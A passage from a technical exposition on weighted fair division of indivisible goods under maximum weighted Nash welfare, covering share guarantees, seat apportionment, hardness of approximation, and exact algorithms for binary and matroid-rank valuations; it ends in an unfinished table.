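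The maximin share ignores weights, so it is unsuitable for unequal claims. If two people share ten identical goods and one has a 90% claim, that person's maximin share is still only five goods. Researchers have proposed several replacements.

Farhadi, Ghodsi and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods to Asymmetric Agents*, define the weighted maximin share. Agent $i$ divides the goods among all the agents as nearly in proportion to the weights as $i$'s own valuation allows, and looks at the agent who comes off worst per unit of weight:

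$$\mathrm{WMMS}_i = \max_{(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)}\ \min_j\ \frac{w_i}{w_j}\,u_i(Z_j).$$

In their example, an agent with a claim of 1/3 values five goods at 9, 4, 4, 4 and 3. Splitting them into bundles worth 8 and 16 matches the claims exactly, so the agent's weighted maximin share is 8. Replacing the other agent with two copies, as in Kalai's argument for bargaining, would give a smaller share, because any division into three bundles leaves one worth at most 7.

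One drawback of an agent's weighted maximin share is that it depends on how the other agents' claims are distributed. Babaioff and colleagues point out that an agent with a 99% claim to 100 identical goods has a weighted maximin share of zero if there are 101 agents, because at least one agent must get nothing.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a simpler definition, the normalised maximin share, which scales the ordinary maximin share by the agent's weight relative to the average:

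$$\mathrm{NMMS}_i = \frac{w_i}{W}\; n\; \mathrm{MMS}_i.$$

For the agent with a 90% claim to ten goods, this is $0.9 \times 2 \times 5 = 9$. With 101 agents and 100 goods, it is zero, as is the weighted version.

The AnyPrice share of Babaioff and colleagues avoids that problem. Agent $i$ has a budget of $w_i/W$, and an adversary sets prices for the goods that add up to 1. The AnyPrice share is the value of the best bundle the agent can be sure of affording, whatever the prices are. Suppose an agent with a 2/5 claim values five goods at 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the good worth 2 costs at most 2/5, the agent can buy it. Otherwise the other goods together cost less than 3/5, so the cheapest two of the three goods worth 1 cost less than 2/5, and the agent can buy those. Either way, the agent gets a value of at least 2. For the person with a 99% claim to 100 identical goods, the AnyPrice share is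 99 goods, however many other agents there are.

MWNW guarantees no positive fraction of the weighted or the normalised maximin share, even for two agents. A construction by Chakraborty and colleagues shows this, and it can be illustrated with two paintings and a lamp. Ann has weight 10 and values each painting at 1 and the lamp at 0. Ben has weight 1 and values each painting at 1,000 and the lamp at 1. If Ann gets both paintings and Ben gets the lamp, the weighted product is $2^{10} \times 1 = 1{,}024$. If Ben also gets one of the paintings, the product falls to $1^{10} \times 1{,}001 = 1{,}001$. MWNW therefore gives Ben only the lamp.

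| | Carol (98%, two rivals) | Ben (1/11, one rival) |
|---|---|---|
| Value received | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional share | 1,961 | 182 |
| Weighted maximin share | 98 | 100 |
| Normalised maximin share | 2.9 | 182 |
| AnyPrice share | 1,001 | 0 |

If Ann's weight were raised to 20, the paintings could be worth a million each to Ben and the outcome would stay the same, so the fraction he gets can be arbitrarily small. Carol's paintings can also be worth any amount to her, so MWNW guarantees no positive fraction of the AnyPrice share either.

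The measures differ on whether Carol or Ben has been wronged. Carol's normalised share is tiny because three people are dividing two attractive goods, so the worst of three bundles can only be the lamp. Ben's AnyPrice share is zero because an adversary could price every good at 1/3, which exceeds his budget of 1/11. Both complaints are easy to understand, so judging the rule by one of these shares alone would be a mistake.

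Some of the shortfall is unavoidable. Farhadi and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee everyone more than $1/n$ of the weighted maximin share, and Chakraborty and colleagues prove the same for the normalised maximin share. Other rules do guarantee $1/n$, which is half for two agents, but maximum weighted Nash welfare gives Ben only about 1% of his weighted share and half a per cent of his normalised one.

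### Identical goods as seats in a parliament

When all goods are identical, dividing them is the same problem as apportioning seats among states or parties, with populations or votes as the weights. If there are $m$ seats and the total weight is $W$, state $i$'s quota is $q_i = m\,w_i/W$. Since seats are indivisible, it is natural to require that each state get its quota rounded down or up. An allocation violates the lower quota if a state gets fewer seats than its quota rounded down, and the upper quota if a state gets more than its quota rounded up.

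With $a_i$ seats for state $i$, MWNW maximises $\sum_i w_i \ln a_i$. At the maximum, moving a seat from $i$ to $j$ cannot help, so

$$w_i \ln\frac{a_i}{a_i - 1} \ge w_j \ln\frac{a_j + 1}{a_j}.$$

Writing $d(a) = 1/\ln\frac{a+1}{a}$ turns this into

$$\frac{w_i}{d(a_i - 1)} \ge \frac{w_j}{d(a_j)},$$

which is the condition that characterises a divisor method. Such a method divides each population by a common number of people per seat and rounds the results, adjusting that number until the seats add up to the right total. The function $d(a)$ is the point between $a$ and $a+1$ where rounding down gives way to rounding up. For MWNW this point is the logarithmic mean of $a$ and $a+1$, meaning their difference divided by the difference of their logarithms. Since $d(0) = 0$, every state gets one seat before any state gets two.

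The United States has used the Huntington-Hill method to apportion seats in its House of Representatives since 1941. The method rounds at the geometric mean of consecutive whole numbers $a$ and $a+1$, which is $\sqrt{a(a+1)}$. Webster's method, which Congress used in some earlier decades, rounds at the halfway point.

| Between | Huntington-Hill | MWNW | Webster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 seats | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
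| 1 and 2 | 1.414 | 1.443 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.449 | 2.466 | 2.5 |
| 10 and 11 | 10.488 | 10.492 | 10.5 |

From one seat upwards, MWNW's rounding point lies about a third of the way from Huntington-Hill's to Webster's. A lower rounding point helps small states most. Lauwers and Van Puyenbroeck (2008) confirm in *Minimally Disproportional Representation* that MWNW favours small states less than Huntington-Hill does and more than Webster does.

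Political scientists and mathematicians arrived at this method separately from the work on fair division. Lauwers and Van Puyenbroeck trace it to an appendix of a 1977 article by Henri Theil and Linus Schrage, who did not recognise it as a divisor method. Agnew (2008), in *Optimal Congressional Apportionment*, derived the logarithmic mean by minimising $\sum_i q_i(\ln q_i - \ln a_i)$. This is equivalent to maximising weighted Nash welfare, because the quotas are fixed and proportional to the weights. Wada (2010), in *Evaluating the Unfairness of Representation With the Nash Social Welfare Function*, made the link to Nash explicit. The method came to be called the logarithmic mean apportionment method, and Wada (2012) uses that name in *A divisor apportionment method based on the Kolm–Atkinson social welfare function*. Within a broad class that includes Huntington-Hill and Webster, Wada finds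 it the least biased of the methods that give every state a seat.

Agnew himself preferred a different rule. The quantity he minimised is a relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another and changes if the two trade places. In statistics, the observed numbers are usually the weights, and here those would be the seats. He therefore favoured the reverse formula, $\sum_i a_i(\ln a_i - \ln q_i)$, which leads to a slightly higher rounding point. Agnew admits that this argument is only an analogy, because seats are not the outcome of a random experiment.

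The choice of method hardly matters for a large parliament. Agnew recalculated the apportionment of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives for every census from 1920 to 2000. The logarithmic method agreed with Huntington-Hill every time except 1970, when it would have moved one seat from South Dakota to Oregon. It differed from Webster in seven of the nine apportionments, by one to three seats each time.

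With few seats, MWNW can violate either a state's lower or its upper quota. Three states with weights 4, 1 and 1 sharing three seats have quotas of 2, 1/2 and 1/2. MWNW gives each state one seat, which puts the large state below its lower quota. Chakraborty and colleagues show a violation of the upper quota with four states of weights 6, 1, 1 and 1 sharing twelve seats. The large state's quota is exactly 8, but it gets 9. The calculation is the same as for the ten coins, because a small state with one seat multiplies the product by 1.

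MWNW can violate the upper quota only when there are at least four agents, and with two agents it meets both quotas. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that, however many agents there are, it divides the combined goods of any two in proportion to their weights, up to rounding. It violates a quota when one agent's rounding errors across these pairs add up in the same direction. In the example of the heirs with four coins, the large heir and any one of the others hold two coins between them, of which she is due 1.78. She gets one, so she is short by 0.78 of a coin in each comparison and by almost two coins overall.

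### Where the failures come from

The failures with Carol's lamp, the four coins and the lower quota all have the same cause. If anyone's utility is zero, the product is zero, whatever the exponents on the other utilities. Weights affect how the rule trades gains against losses among people who already have something, but not who gets a first good when there is just enough for everyone.

Ben's case involves no zeros, since Ann would still have had a painting. The logarithm is steep when a bundle is small, and the weight multiplies that steepness. Going from two paintings to one lowers Ann's term in the weighted sum of logarithms by $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.93$, while multiplying Ben's utility by 1,001 raises his term by only $\ln 1{,}001 \approx 6.91$. If Ann had a hundred paintings, losing one would lower her term by about 0.10, and Ben would get it as long as it raised his utility by at least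 about 11%. This kind of failure therefore becomes less severe as the goods become small relative to what the agents hold.

The large state exceeds its upper quota because each of the three small states, with a quota of 1.33, loses a third of a seat, and the thirds add up to a whole seat for the large state. The steepness of the logarithm doesn't cause this failure and if anything works against it, by rounding small states up a little earlier. Webster's method also gives the large state nine seats, and under Huntington-Hill eight and nine tie. Divisor methods in general can break the quotas, but, as Lauwers and Van Puyenbroeck explain, they avoid the population paradox, in which a state that grows faster than another loses a seat to it.

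### How far the defences go

One defence of MWNW is that it gives everyone something whenever possible. The US Constitution sets a precedent by guaranteeing every state at least one representative. This has little effect on the large states when 435 seats are divided among 50 states, but when three seats are divided among three states, the largest loses half of what it is due. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the weights mean. For example, if Carol stands for a group of 98 people, the rule gives the group one lamp to share so that two individuals can each have a painting.

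The protection this defence relies on is also very weak. Ben receives only a two-thousandth of the estate by his own valuation, and everyone would still have received something if he had been given a painting.

The other defence is that no rule can satisfy all these standards together. WEF1 and WPROP1, for example, conflict. For any two different values $x$ and $x'$, Chakraborty and colleagues construct an instance with identical goods in which no allocation satisfies both WPROP$(x, 1-x)$ and WPROP$(x', 1-x')$. The same follows for the envy standards.

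Thirteen coins and four heirs with weights 17, 1, 1 and 1 show this for $x = 1/2$ and $x' = 0$. A small heir with no coins would fail WPROP$(1/2, 1/2)$, because half a coin is less than $(13-2)/20 = 0.55$, so each small heir needs at least one coin. The large heir's proportional share is 11.05 coins, so WPROP1 requires at least eleven for her. Satisfying both conditions would therefore take fourteen coins, one more than there are. MWNW gives the large heir ten coins and the others one each, which satisfies WPROP$(1/2, 1/2)$ and narrowly fails WPROP1. There is little reason to fault MWNW for this, since every allocation that satisfies WPROP$(1/2, 1/2)$ here fails WPROP1.

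The standards do not conflict in the four-coin example, because giving the heir with weight 8 two coins, two of the others one each and the last heir none satisfies WPROP$(x, 1-x)$ for every $x$ at once. The impossibility also does not explain why MWNW fails every member of the family, because for each single $x$ there is a rule that always satisfies WPROP$(x, 1-x)$.

The defence is stronger for envy. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a rule that always respects both quotas cannot guarantee WEF$(x, 1-x)$ for any $x$ either, so failing all of these standards does not show that a rule is unreasonable. With weights 4, 1 and 1 and three seats, WEF$(1, 0)$ requires one seat for each state, which is the MWNW allocation. WEF$(0, 1)$ requires all three seats for the large state, while the quotas require exactly two for that state.

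## Why the best allocation is hard to compute or even approximate

With divisible goods, repeated small improvements lead to the allocation that MWNW selects. But two heirs can divide $m$ indivisible goods in $2^m$ ways, and small improvements can stop before reaching the best one. For Ann and Ben, for example, only swapping the car and the piano would have helped.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

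### Two heirs who agree on every value

Finding the best allocation is NP-hard even for two agents with identical additive valuations. Suppose Ann and Ben inherit five goods, which both value at 7, 8, 9, 11 and 13. The total is 48, so if Ben's bundle is worth $x$, Ann's is worth $48 - x$. With equal weights, the product is

$$x(48 - x) = 576 - (x - 24)^2,$$

which is largest at an even split. Here an even split exists, because 11 + 13 and 7 + 8 + 9 both equal 24.

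For a longer list, it may be hard to tell whether an even split exists. This is the Partition problem, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that always found the greatest product would solve it, because we could run the algorithm on the list for two heirs with equal weights and check whether the two bundles have the same value.

Unequal weights move the peak of the weighted product. Suppose the goods are worth $T$ in total, Ben has weight $w$ and receives goods worth $x$, and Ann has weight $1 - w$ and receives the rest. The logarithm of the product is $w \ln x + (1-w)\ln(T - x)$. This function is concave and its slope is zero when $w/x = (1-w)/(T-x)$, so its only peak is at $x = wT$. We can place the peak at any target $t$ by setting $w = t/T$. The best allocation then gives Ben exactly $t$ whenever some of the goods add up to $t$. Deciding whether they do is the Subset Sum problem, of which Partition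 is the case $t = T/2$.

With the same five goods and a weight of 1/3, Ben's target is 16, which the goods worth 7 and 9 meet exactly. With a weight of 1/4, his target is 12. No bundle is worth exactly 12, because no single good is worth 12 and any two are worth at least 15.

NP-hardness does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be. 3SAT, a problem in NP, asks whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the number of steps needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that this does not establish that P = NP. For Subset Sum, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists an algorithm that takes on the order of $2^{0.49m}$ steps for $m$ numbers, which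 is still more than 500 trillion steps for a hundred goods.

### Near misses cost little

These reductions show that the exact optimum is hard to find, but they do not rule out getting very close to it. When Ben has weight 1/4, the unreachable target of 12 would give a weighted geometric mean of 27.35. The two nearest bundles do almost as well:

| Ben's value | Ann's value | $x^{1/4}(48-x)^{3/4}$ |
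|---|---|---|
| 11 | 37 | 27.321 |
| 12 (unreachable) | 36 | 27.354 |
| 13 | 35 | 27.324 |

The best available allocation gives Ben the good worth 13. Giving him the good worth 11 instead would lower the product by about 0.01%. Because the product is nearly flat around its peak, an algorithm can get the answer to Subset Sum wrong and still achieve almost the maximum product.

For two heirs, the following method gets as close to the optimum as anyone likes, even if they value the goods differently:

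1. Go through the goods one at a time, and keep a list of the pairs of utilities that Ann and Ben could have so far.
2. After each good, round every utility down to the nearest point on a grid whose points are a factor of $1 + \varepsilon/m$ apart. If several allocations lead to the same pair of rounded utilities, keep only one of them.
3. After the last good, choose the pair with the greatest weighted product.

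Rounding $m$ times lowers each utility by a factor of at most $(1+\varepsilon/m)^m < e^{\varepsilon}$, so the weighted geometric mean falls by at most the same factor. The method uses the weights only in its last step, so it works for any weights.

The number of grid points per agent grows polynomially with the size of the input, but with $n$ agents the list can contain as many entries as that number raised to the power $n$. The method is therefore efficient only when the number of agents is fixed. *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences* (2023) reports approximation schemes of this kind for that case. The hardness described below arises only as the number of agents grows, so it does not apply to four brothers dividing their furniture.

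### A limit on approximation

An algorithm has approximation factor $c$ if it always achieves at least $1/c$ of the optimum. The factors here are for the weighted geometric mean of the utilities, with weights that sum to 1. For a hundred equally weighted utilities, a factor of 1.07 in the geometric mean is a factor of about 870 in the product.

The known lower bounds on the approximation factor are for equal weights. They also apply to the weighted problem, because equal weights are a special case of it.

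Lee (2015) proved the first such bound in *APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items*. APX-hardness means that no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP (*On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations*, 2024). Lee started from networks of $N$ points in which each point has three links. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every link. It is NP-hard to distinguish networks that have a cover of about $0.5103N$ points from those in which every cover needs at least about $0.5155N$.

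Lee turns each point and each link into an agent and creates three kinds of goods:

- There are $0.5103N$ point goods, each worth 1 to every point agent.
- Each link agent has a private good, worth about 2/3 to that agent and nothing to anyone else.
- For each end of each link there is a shared good, worth 1/3 to the point agent and slightly more than 1/3 to the link agent.

If a small cover exists, every agent can have a utility of at least 1. The agents for points in the cover take the point goods, and the agent for each other point takes its three shared goods. Each link has an end in the cover, so at least one shared good is left for the link's agent, who also gets the private good.

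If every cover is larger, some links have neither end among the points with point goods. Both of those points need all their shared goods to reach 1, and the link agent needs one of the same goods. Lee shows that at least about $0.0017N$ point agents then end up with only 2/3. Each shared good they go without can raise some link agent from 1 to about 4/3, but together the two changes multiply the product by 8/9. There are $2.5N$ agents, so the geometric mean falls by a factor of

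$$\Big(\frac{9}{8}\Big)^{0.0017/2.5} \approx 1.00008.$$

No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee a factor below 1.00008 unless P = NP. The factor is so close to 1 because the two kinds of network differ by only about 1% in the size of the smallest cover, and this difference affects few agents. Approximation can be hard even when valuations are simple. In *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare in 2-Value Instances*, Akrami, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2021) proved a bound of 1.000015 for instances in which every good is worth either 4 or 5 to each agent.

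Jugal Garg, Martin Hoefer and Kurt Mehlhorn raised the bound to $\sqrt{8/7} \approx 1.069$. They started from a problem with a much wider gap, in which the goal is to satisfy as many equations as possible. Each equation has three variables, which can be 0 or 1, and only needs to hold modulo 2. Random guessing satisfies half of the equations on average, and it is NP-hard to do noticeably better even when almost all of them can hold at once.

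### Large goods and small goods

*Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, May 2026) gives the strongest bound so far, $\sqrt[3]{81/65} \approx 1.0761$, using a group of agents who share two kinds of goods.

Each agent's name is a string of $R$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are $3^R$ agents. There are enough large goods for exactly two thirds of them, and every agent values one large good far more than all the small goods together. Each small good is worth the same amount to four agents and nothing to the others. The values of the small goods add up to 1.

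Two of those four agents' names, $x$ and $y$, can be any strings, and the other two names are $x + y$ and $x + 2y$. We add digit by digit and keep only the remainder after dividing by 3. For example, the strings 12 and 01 give 10 and 11.

In every position, at least one of the four strings has a 0. Either $y$ has a 0 there, or the digits of $x$, $x+y$ and $x+2y$ are all different, so one of them is 0. In the example, the first digits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the second digits are 2, 1, 0 and 1.

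This makes one kind of allocation very efficient. For any chosen position, the large goods go to the two thirds of agents who have a 1 or a 2 there. Every small good has value for at least one agent with a 0 in that position, so the remaining third can receive all the small goods and share them equally.

Now suppose that no single position has much influence on who gets a large good. Any two of the four strings are independent of each other, although all four together are not. By a theorem of Elchanan Mossel, the four agents then receive large goods about as often as they would if all four strings were independent. The chance that all four have one is

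$$\Big(\frac{2}{3}\Big)^4 = \frac{16}{81}.$$

When that happens, the small good is worthless to everyone who lacks a large good, so at most 65/81 of the small goods' value can reach the remaining third. The full construction adds a little random noise to the digits, as Mossel's theorem requires, but the effect on these figures can be made arbitrarily small.

The bound follows from comparing the two cases. Let there be $n$ agents, and let a large good be worth $L$. In the good case, $2n/3$ agents have about $L$ each, and the other $n/3$ have $3/n$ each, so the geometric mean is about

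$$L^{2/3}\Big(\frac{3}{n}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

In the bad case, the best allocation still gives nobody two large goods. Moving the second one to an agent without any would at most halve the giver's utility and would multiply the recipient's many times over. The agents without large goods share at most 65/81 between them, and for a given total the product is greatest when the shares are equal. The geometric mean is therefore at most about

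$$L^{2/3}\Big(\frac{3}{n}\cdot\frac{65}{81}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

The wasted small goods go to agents who already have large ones, so they add almost nothing. Dividing the first expression by the second gives $(81/65)^{1/3} \approx 1.0761$. About 20% of the small goods' value is lost, but only a third of the agents bear the loss, so the geometric mean falls by about 7%.

A similar construction works whenever the number of possible digits is a prime $p$. Then $p + 1$ agents value each small good, and a fraction $(p-1)/p$ of the agents receive large goods.

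| Possible digits | Agents per small good | Small-good value lost | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | $(8/7)^{1/2} \approx 1.069$ |
| 3 | 4 | 16/81 | $(81/65)^{1/3} \approx 1.076$ |
| 5 | 6 | about 0.26 | about 1.063 |

With two digits, the calculation gives Garg, Hoefer and Mehlhorn's bound. More digits increase the loss but concentrate it on a smaller share of the agents, and Viswanathan finds that three digits are best.

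### The Unique Games Conjecture

A single group of agents is easy to solve, because one can pick a position and get the good allocation. Viswanathan makes the problem hard by linking many such groups so that the positions chosen in different groups must match.

The matching comes from a problem called unique games. An instance is a network in which each point must receive one of $R$ labels. Each link has a rule that pairs each label at one end with exactly one label at the other. For example, with labels 0, 1 and 2, a link might require the second label to be one more than the first, wrapping around from 2 to 0.

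If some labelling satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. In a connected network, we can try each label for one point and follow the links, which determine all the other labels. The method fails if even a few rules conflict, because one wrong step spoils everything after it. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that this difficulty is severe. For every small $\delta > 0$, according to the Unique Games Conjecture, there is a number of labels $R$ for which it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of instance:

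- Some labelling satisfies at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of the rules.
- No labelling satisfies even a fraction $\delta$ of them.

In Viswanathan's reduction, the network has two sides, with links only between them. Each point on one side becomes a group of $3^R$ agents with its own large goods. Choosing a position in a group corresponds to choosing a label for the point. The four agents who value a small good come from groups linked to the same point on the other side. The rules on the links determine how positions in one group correspond to positions in another.

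If a labelling satisfies nearly all the rules, the chosen positions match, and nearly every small good can go to an agent who has no large good. Some extra goods make up for the few groups where the rules fail. If no labelling satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the rules, no allocation can do much better than the 65/81 limit. Any allocation that did would depend strongly on particular positions in many groups, and those positions would give a labelling that satisfies more than that fraction of the rules.

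A polynomial-time algorithm with a factor below 1.0761 could therefore tell the two kinds of instance apart. When Viswanathan published the bound, nobody had proved that telling them apart is NP-hard. The closest result was from 2018, when Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof that it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where nearly half the rules can hold from instances where almost none can (Windows on Theory, *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture*, 2018). That result is not enough for Viswanathan's bound, because the good case there requires that nearly all the rules can hold.

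An internal OpenAI model has since proved the full conjecture. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 in a collection introduced by its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The proof gives a polynomial-time procedure that turns any 3SAT formula into a unique games instance. Nearly all of the instance's rules can hold at once if the formula can be true, and almost none can if it cannot. The proof also has a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

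*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper very hard to read and wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Such a code represents a label by many bits, so that a few random checks reveal whether the bits represent any label. Viswanathan's groups use the standard code, called the long code, in which the bits record who gets a large good. Moshkovitz noted that the new proof does not use the long code.

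With the conjecture proved, the bound of 1.0761 depends only on P ≠ NP, as Lee's does.

### How far the algorithms are from the limit

The best polynomial-time algorithm for the weighted problem with additive valuations has an approximation factor of about $e^{1/e} \approx 1.445$. With equal weights, Viswanathan has improved on $e^{1/e}$ by roughly $10^{-80}$, according to *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026). If the greatest possible geometric mean is 100, these algorithms guarantee about 69, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 93 unless P = NP. Nobody knows where the limit lies between these two numbers.

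Some other problems no longer have such a gap. Max-Cut asks for a division of the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that it is NP-hard to beat the factor of the best-known algorithm, by Michel Goemans and David Williamson.

The theory that gives such exact limits covers problems where each variable can take any value, so it does not apply to Viswanathan's test. If agents could go without large goods, no small good would be wasted and the test would be trivial. The test works only because the product rule ensures that two thirds of the agents receive a large good.

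The hard instances behind all these bounds also have equal weights, so they leave open whether unequal weights make the optimum harder to approximate.

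## Cases in which the best allocation can be computed exactly

The instances used to prove the hardness results all mix goods of different sizes. If every good is worth either 1 or 0 to each agent, there are no sizes to balance, and an algorithm can find an MWNW allocation in polynomial time for any weights. These binary valuations limit what people can express, but they are easy to collect. *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations* (Suksompong and Teh, 2022) gives the example of libraries dividing books, where each library only has to say which books are relevant to it.

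### Passing goods along a chain

Suppose Ann has weight 2, Ben and Carol have weight 1 each, and they divide four goods.

| | Atlas | Globe | Clock | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (weight 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben (weight 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol (weight 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suksompong and Teh's algorithm hands out the goods one at a time and keeps the allocation optimal for the goods handed out so far. An agent who receives a new good may pass on a good they already hold to another agent who wants it, who may do the same. Every agent along such a chain ends up with as many wanted goods as before, except the last, who has one more. The algorithm finds which agents a chain can reach and ends the chain at the agent that gives the best allocation.

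1. The atlas goes to Ann, the only person who wants it.
2. Ann and Ben both want the globe. It goes to Ben, so that two people have something.
3. Ben and Carol both want the clock. It goes to Carol, so that all three have something.
4. Only Carol wants the lamp. If she keeps it along with the clock, the product is $1^2 \times 1 \times 2 = 2$. If she passes the clock to Ben and he keeps the globe too, the product is again 2. If Ben then passes the globe to Ann, it is $2^2 \times 1 \times 1 = 4$, so the algorithm uses the whole chain.

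Ann ends up with the atlas and the globe, Ben with the clock and Carol with the lamp. A search limited to single transfers that raise the product would not have found this allocation. When Carol has both the clock and the lamp, Ann wants neither, and taking Ben's globe would leave him with nothing.

For $n$ agents and $m$ goods, the algorithm takes on the order of $mn(m+n^2)$ steps. It never needs to rearrange more than one chain, because adding a good that somebody wants raises exactly one agent's utility by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. To see why nobody loses, suppose agent $i$ has fewer goods in the new optimum than before. A chain of transfers then leads from $i$ to some agent $j$ who now has more. Because the old allocation was optimal, moving one good along this chain would have lowered $i$'s weighted log utility by at least as much as it raised $j$'s. Since $i$ now has fewer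 goods and $j$ has more, moving one back would raise $i$'s weighted log utility by at least as much as it lowered $j$'s. The result would be at least as good as the new allocation, so $i$ can lose only when there is a tie.

### Ties, new arrivals and honest reports

Ties need a fixed rule. If Ann and Ben have equal weights and both want a single good, either may have it. A rule that broke the tie arbitrarily could switch the good from Ann to Ben merely because somebody added a good that neither wants. Suksompong and Teh put the agents in a fixed order. Among all MWNW allocations, their version of the rule picks one that gives the first agent as much as possible, then the second, and so on. It also leaves goods that nobody wants unassigned. For yes-or-no valuations and any weights, they prove that this version has three properties:

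- Resource-monotonicity: an extra good never lowers anyone's utility.
- Population-monotonicity: an extra agent never raises the utility of anyone who was already there.
- Group-strategyproofness: no group of agents can misreport what they want in a way that gives every member more.

The chain argument proves the first property. For parliamentary seats, this property rules out the Alabama paradox, in which a state loses a seat because the parliament grows. Population-monotonicity holds because, if the new agent leaves again, the algorithm can hand out that agent's goods one at a time without making any remaining agent worse off at any step.

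Leaving unwanted goods unassigned helps keep people's reports honest. Suppose only Ann wants the lamp, both she and Ben want the clock, and Ann comes first in the order. If both report truthfully, Ann gets the lamp and Ben gets the clock. If Ann denied wanting the lamp, she would get the clock instead because she comes first. She would then end up with both goods if the rule also gave her the unclaimed lamp.

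Some collusion remains possible. In the example with four goods, if Ben says he wants only the globe, the rule must give it to him, which leaves Ann with the atlas and Carol with the clock and the lamp. Ben gets one good either way, but his lie moves a good from Ann to Carol. Suksompong and Teh use the same preferences, with equal weights, to show that the rule fails strong group-strategyproofness, which also forbids lies that help some members of a group and leave the others no worse off.

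With general additive valuations, the rule loses all three properties, even when weights are equal. One small estate is enough to show this.

| | Car | Painting | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Before anyone finds the piano, Ann gets the car and Ben the painting, since no other division gives both of them something. With the piano, the product is largest when Ann gets only the piano and Ben gets the rest, at $3 \times 3 = 9$. Giving Ann both the car and the piano yields only $7 \times 1 = 7$. The extra good therefore lowers Ann's utility from 4 to 3. She could get the car back by claiming that the piano is worthless to her, so the rule is not strategyproof either. If Carol joins them and wants only the piano, the rule must give it to her and return the car to Ann, so Ann gains from having another rival. None of these outcomes involves a tie, so no tie-breaking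 rule would change them.

One property still holds for general additive values: raising an agent's weight never lowers that agent's utility. Suksompong and Teh (2023) call this weight-monotonicity in *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations*. Suppose everyone has positive utility, and allocation $A$ is optimal before $w_i$ rises by $\delta$ and $B$ is optimal afterwards. The change adds $\delta \ln u_i$ to every allocation's score. Since $A$ scored at least as high as $B$ before the change, $B$ can be optimal afterwards only if agent $i$'s utility is at least as high in $B$ as in $A$.

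Monotonicity and honesty are not enough to recommend a rule. Suppose the first agent takes every good they want, then the second takes what they want from the remainder, and so on. Suksompong and Teh point out that this procedure has all three properties and is Pareto optimal, but if everyone wants every good, the first agent gets everything. Taking turns is fairer but can be wasteful, as it can with other additive valuations.

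### Goods that stop adding value

Under matroid-rank valuations, each added good raises the value of a bundle by either 0 or 1, and a good that adds nothing to a bundle also adds nothing to any larger bundle that contains it. These valuations cover cases such as students choosing classes, who may want several but cannot use two that meet at the same time.

Chains are harder to find here because what an agent can use depends on what the agent gives up. If Ben has a place in one morning class and one afternoon class, he can accept a different morning class only by giving up his old one. The algorithm therefore searches a network of goods instead of agents. A link runs from one good to another if the holder of the first could swap it for the second without losing value. Using a shortest chain ensures that several swaps by the same agent do not interfere with one another.

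Suksompong and Teh use this method to extend the polynomial-time algorithm, the monotonicity properties and group-strategyproofness to matroid-rank valuations. Because the chain argument relies only on the logarithm's diminishing gains from each further good, their proofs cover every rule that maximises $\sum_i w_i f(u_i)$ for an increasing concave function $f$, with the same tie-breaking.

These properties therefore give no reason to prefer the weighted product to another concave rule. The choice hardly matters when weights are equal, because all strictly concave functions select the same allocations for these valuations, but it affects how much envy remains when weights are unequal.

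### The weighted harmonic rule

Montanari and colleagues design $f$ to meet a chosen envy standard WEF$(x, 1-x)$. For $x$ below 1, Montanari and colleagues maximise

$$\sum_i w_i H_{u_i,x}, \qquad H_{k,x} = \frac{1}{1-x} + \frac{1}{2-x} + \dots + \frac{1}{k-x}.$$

When $x = 1$, the first term would be infinite. The rule then maximises the number of agents with positive utility and leaves that term out.

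The reason for these fractions becomes clear when a good moves from agent $j$ to an agent $i$ who wants it. The sum gains $w_i/(u_i + 1 - x)$ and loses $w_j/(u_j - x)$. At the maximum the gain cannot exceed the loss, so

$$\frac{u_i + (1-x)}{w_i} \ge \frac{u_j - x}{w_j}.$$

Under yes-or-no valuations, every wanted good is worth 1, so this implies WEF$(x, 1-x)$. The harmonic rule guarantees the standard because its optimality condition has the same form.

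The logarithm rises by $\ln\frac{k+1}{k}$ when an agent goes from $k$ goods to $k+1$. Matching this increase to $1/(k+1-x)$ requires $x = 1$ for the first good, about 0.56 for the second, about 0.53 for the third and values approaching 0.5 after that. No single $x$ fits, which is why MWNW fails WEF$(x, 1-x)$ for every $x$. Montanari and colleagues prove that the harmonic rule for $x$ is the only rule of the form $\sum_i w_i f(u_i)$ that guarantees WEF$(x, 1-x)$, apart from multiplying $f$ by a positive constant or adding a constant to it.

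Someone still has to choose $x$, and the choice can matter a great deal. For the four gold coins and the heirs with weights 8, 1, 1 and 1, the harmonic rule gives these results:

| Value of $x$ | Coins for the heir with weight 8 |
|---|---|
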